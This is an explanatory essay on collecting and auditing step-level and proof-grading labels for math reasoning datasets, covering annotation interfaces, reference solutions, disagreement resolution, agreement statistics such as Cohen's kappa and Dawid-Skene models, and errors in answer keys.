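OpenAI collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. For training, Lightman and colleagues discarded the labels used for quality control and those from tasks that the labeller had been unable to complete, which left about 800,000. ProcessBench discarded a similar share, about 30% of its solutions, but mainly because the annotators failed to agree. The quarter discarded from PRM800K does not measure disagreement. Part of that loss was planned, since every labeller answers the same gold questions and nobody trains on the results.

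### The screen

Annotation software limits which labels a project can collect. *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, from the documentation of the annotation tool Potato, describes two modes. In the default mode, annotators mark only the first error. In the other, they rate each step independently. Only the second mode can have a neutral button, because a first-error label cannot record a neutral judgment. PRM800K used neutral labels but stopped at the first negative step, so a project copying it in Potato would need the second mode and an instruction telling annotators when to stop.

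Another choice is how much of a solution to show annotators at once. For *ARBOR* (2026), a method for locating failures in long traces, annotators saw cards with a flagged step, the steps around it and a description of the supposed failure. They only had to decide whether the description was right. This is quicker than reading a whole trace and measures how often a flag is justified, but it leaves out errors that no method has flagged. Annotators found the flag justified on 110 of the 176 cards on which they reached a decision.

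People who grade whole proofs need more on the screen. INSAIT's *How to Use the Grading Tool*, a guide for judges of model-written proofs, describes an interface with the problem at the top, the model's attempt on the left and a reference solution on the right. Judges have to explain every grade in writing. The guide strongly encourages them to grade all attempts at one problem before starting the next, which makes sense if understanding the problem takes much of the time. Judges can also report a faulty problem, and everyone else then sees the report in a red box. This saves work, but later judges no longer assess the problem independently.

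### A final answer or a full solution

Projects differ in what they show annotators. PRM800K's labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. Lightman and colleagues worried that a solution would bias labellers towards one way of solving the problem, whereas the answer could help them correct their own misunderstandings. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues provided both the answer and a reference solution after their doctoral-level annotators had hesitated over olympiad problems.

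The worry about bias has some support. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a reference solution and at first also asked them to correct the mistaken step. Some corrections stayed too close to the reference, even when the model's earlier steps followed a different, valid approach. This observation is informal and concerns writing corrections rather than finding errors, but an annotator who rewrites a step to match the reference could also mark a step wrong because it doesn't match. Zheng and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling annotators to verify the model's solution step by step.

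Reference material can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or made no physical sense. INSAIT warns judges that its reference solutions, which a program extracted, may contain mistakes, and tells them to accept any valid proof.

PRM800K's choice has risks too. Without a solution to consult, an annotator may spend a long time on a hard problem and still be unsure. The final answer is also a strong hint, since a solution with a wrong answer must contain an error, while a right answer makes the reasoning look sound. Yeadon and colleagues measured the effect of this hint on eight models, which looked for errors in 237 solutions with and without the correct answer. When given the answer, the models flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions with a wrong final answer. They flagged 8 points fewer of the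 solutions with a right answer but a faulty argument, though there were only 24 of these and the confidence interval includes zero.

The experiment also tested the effect of a wrong key. When seven of the judges received each faulty solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, the share they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer. A false key also led the judges to flag many sound solutions, and in 83% of these new flags they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning although it was correct.

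These figures can't be assumed to hold for people, who may rely on the key less or more than a model does. But Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their own labels. They knew the reference answers when they settled the labels, which may have made subtle errors easier to miss in solutions with right answers.

For school competition problems, annotators probably need only the final answer. For olympiad problems, I expect withholding the solution to do more harm than biasing the annotator with it, because an annotator who can't follow the mathematics can't check the steps.

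Annotators could also read the solution and record a verdict before seeing the reference. Yeadon and colleagues tested this order with automatic judges. The judges identified the exact first wrong step in 42% of faulty solutions when they recorded a verdict first, compared with 38% when they saw the reference from the start and 26% when they never saw it. The gain over showing the reference from the start is small, and a second look takes extra time, but the procedure leaves a record of which verdicts the reference changed.

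### Permission not to answer

Annotators sometimes can't judge a solution, so a protocol has to give them an alternative to guessing. INSAIT's form has separate boxes for three situations. Judges who are unsure about a borderline grade still give one, but tick "uncertain" and explain why. Those who lack the necessary knowledge tick "out of depth", and the problem goes to another judge. If a proof consists of dozens of lines of convoluted computation, judges can mark it as too tedious, and nobody else has to read it. The guide also gives examples of misuse, such as ticking "uncertain" after reading only part of a proof.

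*MM-THEBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning by models that also process images, lets annotators tick "Too Complex" only after they have spent five minutes on a question. PRM800K's labellers could give up on a problem or report it as broken, and they could mark a step as unsure if the instructions didn't cover it. The researchers asked them to use the unsure label sparingly and promised to review such steps and update the rules.

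Annotators can't always answer a question from the text alone. Those working on *ARBOR* had to judge whether a model had given up on an approach too early. On 11 cards, about an eighth of those on this kind of failure, they couldn't tell whether the approach was still workable. If they had been forced to answer, their answers would have looked like any other label in the dataset.

When annotators abstain, the dataset becomes easier than the material it came from. If they can skip tedious proofs, the labels provide little information about errors in long computations, and a judge that performs well on the remaining proofs may still grade the skipped ones poorly.

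### Settling disagreements

The simplest way to settle disagreements between annotators is to add more annotators. Zheng and colleagues began with three experts per solution and added up to two more until three gave the same label. *TrajAudit* had two annotators label everything and gave unresolved disagreements to a third, more experienced person.

An arbiter always produces a label, but that label is one person's judgment. Yeadon and colleagues had one set of labels from physicists and another from a debate between models. The lead author settled disagreements between the two sets without seeing which set each label came from, so he could not favour the physicists. He decided the labels for 42 of the 237 solutions, including 16 of the 24 with a right answer and a faulty argument, which were the cases of most interest to the study.

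Sun and colleagues had their annotators argue instead. For LSR-Ben, three people independently marked the first wrong step, chose the kind of error and wrote down why the step was wrong. They could skip a solution if they didn't know enough about the subject, and a replacement then stepped in if only two labels remained. If the three did not all agree, the procedure continued as follows:

1. Each annotator saw the conflicting labels and the reasons for them, and either accepted another label or wrote a rebuttal.
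2. If they still disagreed, each read the others' rebuttals and decided whether to change the label.
3. If at least two of the three then agreed, their label stood. If all three still differed, Sun and colleagues discarded the solution.

LSR-Ben also discarded solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that its annotators had judged free of error. In total, it lost about 15%, half the share that ProcessBench lost. The lower loss doesn't make its labels better, because LSR-Ben required only two matching labels, compared with three for ProcessBench, and gave its annotators two chances to change their minds.

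All three annotators ended in agreement on between 72% and 92% of the remaining solutions, depending on the field. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign of quality, but they counted after the exchange, so the figure, like the second score in *DeliChess*, includes people who changed their label after seeing someone else's.

### Truth or the most confident colleague

Suppose three annotators judge whether a solution is sound, and each is independently right 70% of the time. A majority vote is then right 78% of the time. If anyone who is right can always convince the others, the group is wrong only when all three start out wrong, so it is right 97% of the time. But if everyone follows the most confident person, and confidence has nothing to do with being right, the group is right 70% of the time, the same as a single annotator. The group ends up unanimous in both of these last two cases, so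 you can't tell from its agreement which one happened.

Research on group reasoning gives some reason for optimism. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave people arguments against their own answers to problems with a demonstrably correct solution, and many switched to the correct answer. *Reasoning in its social, cultural and argumentative context*, a University of Neuchâtel page about the same research, attributes groups' success on logical and mathematical tasks to the exchange of arguments rather than to the greater confidence of the member who is right.

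Hearing the reason for an answer persuades people much more effectively than seeing the answer alone. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that a counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. An annotator who alone has noticed a subtle error is in a similar position to someone with the counterintuitive answer. She may be outvoted under ProcessBench's rule, which adds votes from colleagues who haven't heard her reasons, whereas LSR-Ben's rule requires the others to read them.

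Studies of the Delphi method are less encouraging. OTexts' *The Delphi method* describes a process in which experts submit forecasts, receive feedback on the group's responses and revise their own, usually over several rounds. LSR-Ben's rebuttals work in much the same way. The method is meant to avoid the pressure of a meeting, but *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright's review of research in social psychology, concludes that some pressure towards consensus remains. For example, a panellist's confidence may signal status rather than expertise. Early Delphi experiments found that the procedure made group estimates more accurate, but how far people moved depended on their distance from the group's median as well as from the truth.

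The two lines of research differ partly because of their tasks. An annotator can show a colleague that 14 × 3 is 42, but a forecaster can't prove a forecast. Written reasons should therefore lead annotators towards the truth when they disagree about a calculation or a misapplied theorem, but are less likely to help when they disagree about whether a proof needed to justify a lemma. If the guideline leaves that open, no argument can settle it, and the annotator who yields may simply be less stubborn. Sun and colleagues also paid by the question, which could give a tired annotator a reason to concede instead of writing a rebuttal.

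Under LSR-Ben's rules, the majority can outvote an annotator who has a good argument. In 8% to 28% of the remaining solutions, depending on the field, one annotator still disagreed at the end, and the majority's label stood. Organisers could test how well the rebuttal rounds work by including gold questions in them. They would keep each annotator's first label, then count how many annotators switch to the correct label and how many switch away from it.

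## How far annotators agree

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to compute but can mislead, because two people who labeled the solutions without reading them would also agree some of the time.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 steps. Each marks 10 steps as wrong, and 5 of these are the same steps.

| | Second annotator: wrong | Second annotator: correct |
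|---|---|---|
| First annotator: wrong | 5 | 5 |
| First annotator: correct | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 steps, so raw agreement is 90%. If they had picked their 10 steps at random, the chance of both marking a given step wrong would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance of both passing it 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance alone would therefore produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

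κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44,

where pₒ is raw agreement and pₑ is chance agreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Most of the 90% agreement comes from steps that neither annotator marked wrong. Of the 15 steps that at least one of them marked wrong, they agreed on only 5. An annotator who approved all 100 steps without reading them would also agree with a careful colleague 90% of the time, but kappa would be 0. Raw agreement therefore overstates how well annotators agree when errors are rare. If each annotator had marked 50 steps wrong, 45 of them in common, raw agreement would still be 90%, but the agreement expected by chance would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

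When errors are very rare, kappa can depend on a single label. If each annotator marks 2 of 100 steps as errors and they share one, raw agreement is 98% and kappa is 0.49. If they share none, raw agreement is still 96%, but kappa falls to −0.02. A low kappa on a nearly error-free dataset is therefore weak evidence that the annotators are bad.

Chance agreement explains much of the gap between two kappas in the DeepMind study by Uesato and colleagues. When annotators judged whether a solution with a right answer was sound, raw agreement was 87% and kappa was 0.34. These figures imply chance agreement of about 80%, which is high because most of those solutions were sound. When annotators named the first wrong step, raw agreement was 92% and kappa was 0.915. This implies chance agreement of only about 6%, since two people rarely pick the same step by luck when there are many to choose from.

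Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators. For larger groups, researchers can average it over all pairs or use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha also works when some annotators skip items, and it can give less weight to small disagreements than to large ones.

### Three matching labels in ProcessBench

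ProcessBench measures agreement by how many annotators it took to get three matching labels, and reports neither kappa nor alpha. Zheng and colleagues took problems from four public test sets and solutions from twelve open Qwen and Llama models, all from 2024 or earlier. The final 3,400 solutions contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers, with 200 of each for the grade-school problems in GSM8K and 500 of each for every one of the three harder sets.

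The doctoral-level annotators had passed an exam and a tutorial, and they worked independently, three to five per solution. The 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded were those on which five labels still contained no three alike, plus a few (under 1%) that ended in a wrong answer although the annotators had found no error. For the rest, they report how often the first three annotators were enough and how often it took all five:

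| Problem set | Error-free: first three agreed | Flawed: first three agreed | Error-free: five needed | Flawed: five needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.9% | 66.7% | 0.5% | 12.1% |
| MATH | 91.9% | 59.4% | 3.4% | 16.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 85.0% | 52.8% | 5.9% | 23.1% |
| Omni-MATH | 80.1% | 47.8% | 6.2% | 26.6% |

Agreement falls as the problems get harder, but it differs more between error-free and flawed solutions. In every set, it is 29 to 33 percentage points lower for flawed solutions. Part of this gap arises because there is only one way to label a solution error-free, whereas three annotators who all notice a flaw must also choose the same step. If two of them place the error at step 4 and the third at step 5, they count as disagreeing, even though all three would reject the solution.

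The sets also differ in how often flawed solutions reached the right answer. Only 7 of the 207 flawed solutions in GSM8K did, compared with 259 of 759 in Omni-MATH. The DeepMind study suggested that people find it harder to agree about flaws that leave the answer correct, so these solutions may account for some of the drop in agreement. Zheng and colleagues do not report agreement for them separately.

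The figures also give a rough idea of how often a single annotator's label matched the final one. The match is 100% where three annotators were enough, 75% where it took four and 60% where it took five. For Omni-MATH, the average is 83% on flawed solutions and 94% on error-free ones. These estimates are optimistic because the annotators' own votes determined the final label and the figures exclude the most disputed solutions.

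ProcessBench scores automatic judges by the harmonic mean of their accuracy on flawed solutions and their accuracy on error-free ones, which is low if either accuracy is low. In the original tests, most process reward models did badly beyond GSM8K and MATH, and general models that Zheng and colleagues prompted to criticise each step did better. Newer judges score much higher. In tests by Sun and colleagues, Gemini-3.8-flash scored 84.4 and the best process reward model 78.3. The same calculation for the annotators' individual labels, averaged over the four sets, gives about 91. The comparison favours the annotators, since they could consult reference solutions, but it suggests that the best judges can improve only a little more before their scores depend on disputed labels.

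### The solutions that disappear

The published agreement figures cover only the solutions kept after labelling. The first three annotators agreed on about 66% of these 3,400 solutions. If the 3,400 are 70% of all the solutions labelled, the total was about 4,860, and the first three annotators agreed on only about 46% of that total. The lower figure is the better guide for planning a similar project.

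Discarding disputed solutions also makes the dataset easier. It removes proofs in which five experts each see a different problem, and an automatic judge might struggle with such proofs.

Some disputes survive the rule, however, because five annotators who split between only two labels always produce three votes for one of them. Suppose experts are evenly divided over whether a solution needed to justify a lemma, so some mark step 6 as the first error and others mark no error. The last annotator to vote then decides the label, and different annotators could have produced the opposite one. Only solutions with at least three different labels can fail the rule, so it removes scattered judgments but keeps many evenly split ones. The evenly split cases are most likely to be among the solutions that needed five annotators.

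The loss of these solutions also affects estimates of how often models reason badly. Among solutions with right answers, the share with faulty reasoning rose from 3.5% in GSM8K to 51.8% in Omni-MATH. It rose with difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, and no model was much worse than the others. But the exact shares depend on which solutions the annotators could agree on. Zheng and colleagues do not report discards separately for flawed and sound solutions with right answers. If, hypothetically, annotators had failed to agree on 40% of the flawed ones in Omni-MATH and 10% of the sound ones, the share before discarding would have been about 62%. The true share, whatever it was, describes open models from 2024, so it is a poor guide to how often current models reach right answers through faulty reasoning.

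### Before and after discussion

ProcessBench's annotators labelled independently, which makes its agreement rates different in kind from those of LSR-Ben, whose annotators were unanimous on 72% to 92% of solutions, depending on the field, after answering each other's objections. (Sun and colleagues also print a total of 76.4%, but this doesn't match their nine fields, which average about 81%.)

Even after discussion, annotators agreed less often on flawed solutions than on error-free ones. In physics, they were unanimous on 93.4% of the error-free solutions and 79.9% of the flawed ones. In abductive reasoning, which means inferring the cause of an observation, the figures were 91.1% and 71.0%. These gaps are smaller than in ProcessBench, but discussion may not be the reason, because the problems, the annotators and the rules for discarding also differ.

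Agreement before discussion shows how closely a second annotator's labels would match the first's. Agreement after discussion also depends on who persuaded whom. Kappa then loses its usual meaning, because its chance term assumes that the annotators labelled independently. A project that lets annotators discuss their labels can report both figures if it saves the labels from before the discussion. Researchers who grade whole proofs often do this.

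### Marks from 0 to 7

Mathematical olympiads usually score a proof from 0 to 7, with partial credit for progress, so graders' scores show how much they disagree as well as whether they do. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) uses this scale for ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs by three models for 145 competition problems. ProofBench is unrelated to the similarly named ProcessBench.

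Five experts with experience of the Putnam competition or national olympiads graded the proofs. They had a marking scheme for each problem, which a model had written from the reference solutions. One scheme, for a problem about the roots of a polynomial, gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position, 2 for deducing that a third polynomial has two zeros in a row, and 2 for proving that this is impossible if all the roots are real and distinct. It limits the mark to 5 if the proof of the last step is flawed. The experts could depart from the scheme when a proof took a different valid route. Before the main work, they graded some proofs together to align their judgments and agree on edge cases.

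Ma and colleagues gave 41% of the proofs, about 180, to more than one expert. The experts' marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, and the experts then settled their disagreements by discussion. This is a generous measure of agreement, because two people choosing marks at random from 0 to 7 would agree this closely 34% of the time, and more often if most marks were low. Many marks were low here, with proofs for the US team selection tests averaging only 1.26 points.

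In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors intended to lower the mark by a particular number of points. Two experts independently graded the resulting 48 solutions, with the marking scheme and a correct solution on the screen. The experts gave the same mark to 28 solutions (58%), were within one point on 41 (85%) and within two on 45 (94%), and differed by three or more on the other 3.

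To summarise such differences in one number, Ospanov and colleagues used quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49.

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one expert gave i points and the other j, Eᵢⱼ is how often this would happen by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty. The penalty is 1/49 for a one-point difference and 9/49 for a three-point difference, so a few large disagreements can outweigh many small ones. The two experts' agreement was 0.76.

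The correlation between their marks was higher, at 0.89. Correlation measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, so it would be perfect even if one expert always gave two points less than the other. These experts gave nearly the same average mark, so the two statistics probably differ because one expert used a wider range of marks.

In a second sample, two experts graded 50 solutions in which a model had inserted the errors. They gave the same mark 51% of the time, less often than on the first set, but their marks never differed by more than one point. The weighted kappa was 0.78. The second result is worse than the first for someone who needs exact marks, but better for someone who mainly wants to avoid large mistakes.

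Both samples made agreement easier, because each error was designed to match a deduction in the experts' marking scheme. Errors that models make on their own may fit the scheme less well. Ospanov and colleagues also cite a study in which graders agreed about 90.4% of the time when they only had to decide whether a competition proof was correct. This is compatible with the 58% figure, because most small differences between graders don't affect a verdict of correct or incorrect.

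Ospanov and colleagues take 0.70 as the minimum for an acceptable automatic judge, and none of the models they tested on the first set reached it. They also compare the models with the experts' 0.76, which is slightly unfair to the experts. The 0.76 measures agreement between two experts before they discussed their marks, whereas each model's score measures its agreement with the mark the experts settled on afterwards. A single expert would probably have come closer to that final mark than to the other expert's initial one.

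### Graduate proofs in GTBench

Graduate-level proofs show how much agreement can vary from one pair of graders to another. Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026), in *GTBench*, asked five models to solve 11 graduate problems in graph theory, once with the bare question and once with an instruction to reason step by step. Three people with experience of grading graduate mathematics scored all the answers without knowing which model had written them. They gave 0, 0.5 or 1 point, then converted their own scores to a verdict of correct or incorrect. Kappa for these verdicts was as follows:

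| Graders | Bare question | Step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| First and third | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Second and third | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.61 |

On a common scale, values from 0.60 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement, and Nader and colleagues consider both averages acceptable. They attribute the disagreement to the subjectivity of partial credit. Converting scores to verdicts may have added to it. If two graders both give a proof 0.5 but one calls it correct and the other incorrect, this counts as a disagreement when kappa is calculated, even though they agree about the proof's quality.

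The differences between pairs may also be partly due to chance. Each figure is based on 55 answers. The graders accepted about a quarter of them on average, so a kappa of 0.68 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 88% and has a standard error of about 0.12. The true uncertainty is larger, because the five answers to each problem tend to cause the same disagreements. The table is therefore not enough to conclude that the first and third graders think alike, or that the step-by-step answers were harder to judge. However, those answers were often much longer. One model's answers averaged 7,611 words, and the graders found it difficult to identify the main argument.

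### Missed errors and differing standards

Some disagreements arise because one annotator overlooked something, and others because both saw the same flaw but weighed it differently. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports examples of both among teaching assistants in a computer science course. Three graduate and three undergraduate assistants shared the grading of 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question, so that one graduate and one undergraduate graded each answer. A model also graded all 30. The answers came from students instead of AI models, but the grading task was similar to ProofBench's, except that graders chose among fixed descriptions of quality instead of assigning points.

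The two assistants grading the same answer chose the same description of the solution's quality 86.7% of the time. When they differed, one had often missed an error. When the model differed from them, it had often found the same mistakes but rated them as more serious, or it had required steps that the course allowed students to skip. On the last part of the question, the two assistants agreed with each other 93.3% of the time, while the model agreed with either kind of assistant only 33.3% of the time. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this gap, since careless graders would also have disagreed with each other.

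Neither raw agreement nor kappa separates the two causes. Suppose that in the example of 100 steps, one annotator had marked 15 steps wrong and the other 5, all of which the first had also marked. Raw agreement would still be 90%, and kappa would be 0.46 instead of 0.44. But in every disagreement, the first annotator would have rejected a step that the second accepted. The first may be applying a stricter standard, or the second may be missing errors. In the original example, each annotator rejected 5 steps that the other accepted, which looks more like oversights on both sides. The full table of labels shows how many steps each annotator rejected that the other accepted, so it is worth publishing alongside kappa.

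The annotators' reasons are better evidence of why they disagree. If one points out that a step divides by zero and the other admits missing it, the second annotator's label was wrong and the organisers can correct it. If the other replies that the gap is too small to matter, the two are using different standards, as experienced mathematicians sometimes do. Collecting more votes will then show which standard more annotators use, but the organisers still have to choose one and state it in the guideline.

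A marking scheme determines what earns partial credit. Experts who reviewed model-written schemes for Ma and colleagues noticed that these gave partial credit for steps along the official solution. For one olympiad problem, a human expert's scheme instead gave credit according to how strong a bound the student had proved. A student who proved a weaker bound by an unusual method could earn points under the human scheme but none under the model's. Graders who share either scheme may agree closely, but their agreement doesn't show which scheme measures progress better. Ma and colleagues also found that an automatic judge's marks were further from the experts' when it used a different scheme from theirs, even a new one from the same model.

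ProcessBench's annotators only had to name a step, so it is unclear how many solutions were discarded because an annotator overlooked something and how many because annotators applied different standards. A sentence of explanation with each label would have helped to distinguish the two. Where standards do differ, a project can also keep each annotator's label. A record that two experts accepted step 6 and three rejected it is more informative than a single label marking the step as wrong.

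## Why agreement is not accuracy

Two annotators who agree can both be wrong. Some researchers still use agreement to estimate how many labels are wrong. The best-documented case is *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems.

### An error rate from double grading

Thirteen judges graded these proofs over four weeks. All had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of their country's selection. They saw the problem, an official solution if there was one and, after the first several hundred proofs, a model's list of possible issues. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a short reason. They abstained or flagged their verdict as uncertain for fewer than 3% of the proofs.

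A proof counted as correct if it would earn at least 5 of 7 points, so a small slip in a computation or an easy missing case was acceptable. It failed if it called a nontrivial step trivial, left out heavy algebra, generalised from a pattern without proof or cited an obscure theorem, though a theorem with its own Wikipedia article was fine. By this standard, 43% of the proofs were correct.

About 10% of the proofs went to a second judge, and the two verdicts matched 90.4% of the time, the figure that Ospanov and colleagues cite. To turn this into an error rate, suppose each judge is wrong with probability p. On a yes-or-no question, two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

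0.904 = (1 − p)² + p².

This simplifies to p(1 − p) = 0.048, which gives p ≈ 5%. Dekoninck and colleagues consider this a low level of noise for such a hard task. The agreement rate has a margin of error of 2.6 points, so p could be anywhere from 3.6% to 6.5% even if the method is sound. The equation also has a second solution, p ≈ 95%, because two judges who are nearly always wrong agree just as often as two who are nearly always right. That solution is clearly implausible, but rejecting it requires knowing more about the judges than how often they agreed.

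### Three assumptions

The equation assumes that all judges are equally good, that they miss flaws as often as they raise false alarms, and that their errors are independent.

The average error rate hardly changes if the judges differ in accuracy. If one is wrong 1% of the time and the other 8.8%, they still agree on 90.4% of proofs, and their average error rate is 4.9%. The difference matters more for individual labels, since most proofs had only one judge, and a label from the weaker judge would be almost nine times as likely to be wrong. The double-graded proofs may also over-represent the better judges. Four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs in a pilot, and roughly 35% of those got a second grade. If the pilot proofs count towards the total, they make up about a fifth of the double-graded proofs but only 6% of the corpus.

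The assumption about false alarms looks doubtful. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error. In the extreme case, judges sometimes miss flaws but never reject a sound proof. If 57 of every 100 proofs are flawed, each judge would then have to miss 9.3% of the flawed ones to produce the observed agreement. The overall error rate would still be 5.3%, but all the wrong labels would be on accepted proofs, so 11% of the accepted proofs would be flawed. Someone who used them as examples of good mathematics would get about twice as many bad ones as the 5% suggests.

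Independence matters most. Let s be the share of proofs that both judges get wrong. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so

average error rate = ½ × disagreement rate + s = 4.8% + s.

This formula needs none of the three assumptions. Double grading measures the first term but not s. Dekoninck and colleagues assumed independence, which in effect set s to p², or about 0.3%. Their 5% is therefore close to the lowest error rate consistent with the agreement figure.

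There are reasons to expect a larger s. A flaw that one former olympiad contestant overlooks is probably harder to see than most, so another is more likely to overlook it too. The judges also had similar training and the same instructions. The same study provides some evidence of shared weaknesses for models. OpenAI's o3 matched the human verdict on 77% of the proofs it had written, compared with 85% to 88% of the proofs by each of the other three models.

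### Shared misses and majority votes

Suppose each judge independently makes errors on 5% of proofs. In the second column of numbers below, 5 of every 100 proofs have a flaw that every judge misses, and the judges still make independent errors on the other 95.

| | Independent errors only | With shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges agree | 90.5% | 91.0% |
| One judge is wrong | 5.0% | 9.8% |
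| A majority of three is wrong | 0.7% | 5.7% |
| A majority of five is wrong | 0.1% | 5.1% |

If three judges each err independently on 5% of proofs, a majority vote is wrong on only 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7% of them. If the judges all misjudge the same 5%, the error rate never falls below 5%, no matter how many judges vote. Agreement even goes up slightly, because judges always agree about the proofs they all misjudge. ProcessBench's requirement of three matching labels has the same weakness. It protects well against one annotator's lapse of attention, but not against a flaw that every annotator misses.

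### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A simple vote also gives careless judges as much weight as careful ones. The standard remedy is a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together, without an answer key. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of video clips labelled for viewers' boredom, confusion and similar states, used it in four steps:

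1. Guess the true label of each item from the labels it received.
2. Treat these guesses as true and calculate each annotator's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to work out the most likely label of each item again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, or until the error rates fall below a threshold.

The error rates of one annotator form a confusion matrix, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains. It contains the probability A(k | y) that the annotator gives label k when the truth is y. If d(y) is how common label y is, the probability that M annotators give the labels k₁ to k_M is

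P(k₁, …, k_M) = Σ d(y) · A₁(k₁ | y) · … · A_M(k_M | y),

where the sum runs over all possible true labels. Multiplying the probabilities is only valid if the annotators err independently once the truth is fixed.

Suppose half of all proofs are flawed. Ada catches 95% of the flawed ones, Ben and Carl catch 60% each, and all three reject 5% of sound proofs. Now Ada rejects a proof that Ben and Carl accept. The odds that it is flawed are

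(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.40 / 0.95)² ≈ 3.4 to 1,

or about 77%. A vote would accept this proof, but the model sides with Ada, because Ben and Carl often miss things and she rarely raises a false alarm.

Simpler versions of the model exist for when labels are scarce. According to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), the full model needs L(L − 1) numbers per annotator for L possible labels, while the simplest version, the one-coin model, needs one. The equation for the Open Proof Corpus is a one-coin model that assumes every judge is equally accurate. First-error labels on a ten-step solution have eleven possible values, so the full model would need 110 numbers per annotator. These numbers would also mean little, since step 4 of one solution has nothing in common with step 4 of another.

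*Snorkel* (2017), a system for building training data from noisy sources, states the model's assumptions. Annotators' labels are independent given the true label, and each annotator's accuracy may depend on the true label but not on the item, so all flawed proofs would be equally hard for a given annotator. Under such assumptions, if every annotator labels every item, the error rate of a majority vote among n annotators with average accuracy α is at most e^(−2n(α − ½)²). With thirty annotators who are each right 80% of the time, the majority would be wrong on fewer than 0.5% of items.

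Real proofs break the second assumption, and the model cannot detect when they do. If Ada, Ben and Carl all accept a flawed proof, the model assigns only a 0.9% chance to a flaw, so flaws that all three miss produce some of its most confident wrong labels. The model can also penalise an annotator who is right. If Ben and Carl both wrongly believe that a certain lemma needs no proof, the first guess matches their majority vote. Ada's objections then count as false alarms, and her later votes lose weight. Gold questions can help because their labels come from outside the group, but only if the organisers have noticed the kind of flaw that the annotators miss.

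### Checking against formal proof

To find shared errors, organisers have to compare the labels with better evidence. In mathematics, the best evidence is a program's check of a proof, though a pass is much more convincing than a failure. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a model audit their Lean-based labels, the model disputed only 1 of the 52 proofs that had passed.

The steps that failed in Lean were often sound. The auditing model read 30 failed steps from each of six classes of error. In the four classes of faults in the formal code, such as a rewriting rule used in the wrong direction, it rated 77% to 93% of the steps mathematically correct and justified. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed these proofs from their data. But the model also rated 13 of the 30 steps sound in each of the two largest classes of supposedly mathematical error. An organiser who used Lean to audit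 human labels in this way would often conclude wrongly that annotators had missed an error.

The same researchers built a test set of 200 proofs and found that four commercial models all disagreed with the labels on the same 26. Each model disagreed with the labels on 20% to 28% of the proofs, so if their disagreements were independent, all four would be expected to disagree on fewer than one proof. Either the models have the same weaknesses or some of the 26 labels are wrong, and the audit makes the second explanation quite plausible. Somebody has to read these proofs to find out, because more models voting on them wouldn't settle it.

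### The answer key of Humanity's Last Exam

Outside mathematics, auditors can compare expert answers with published research. In 2025, FutureHouse did this for the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using independent experts and its own AI agent for searching scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

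Part of the explanation is that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The selection of questions made this worse. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that the organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, kept only questions that leading models failed. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed. A question with a wrong official answer passes easily, because a model that solves it correctly is marked as failing. If 5% of the attempts had wrong official answers and no model matched them, 3,500 such questions would pass and make up 27% of those kept.

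The organisers' own figures are lower. They had students from leading US universities fully solve a sample of 200 questions, revised the dataset and repeated the exercise with 200 other questions. Auditors, organisers and question writers discussed every reported error until they agreed. The estimated disagreement rate after this process was 15.4%. A separate review of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

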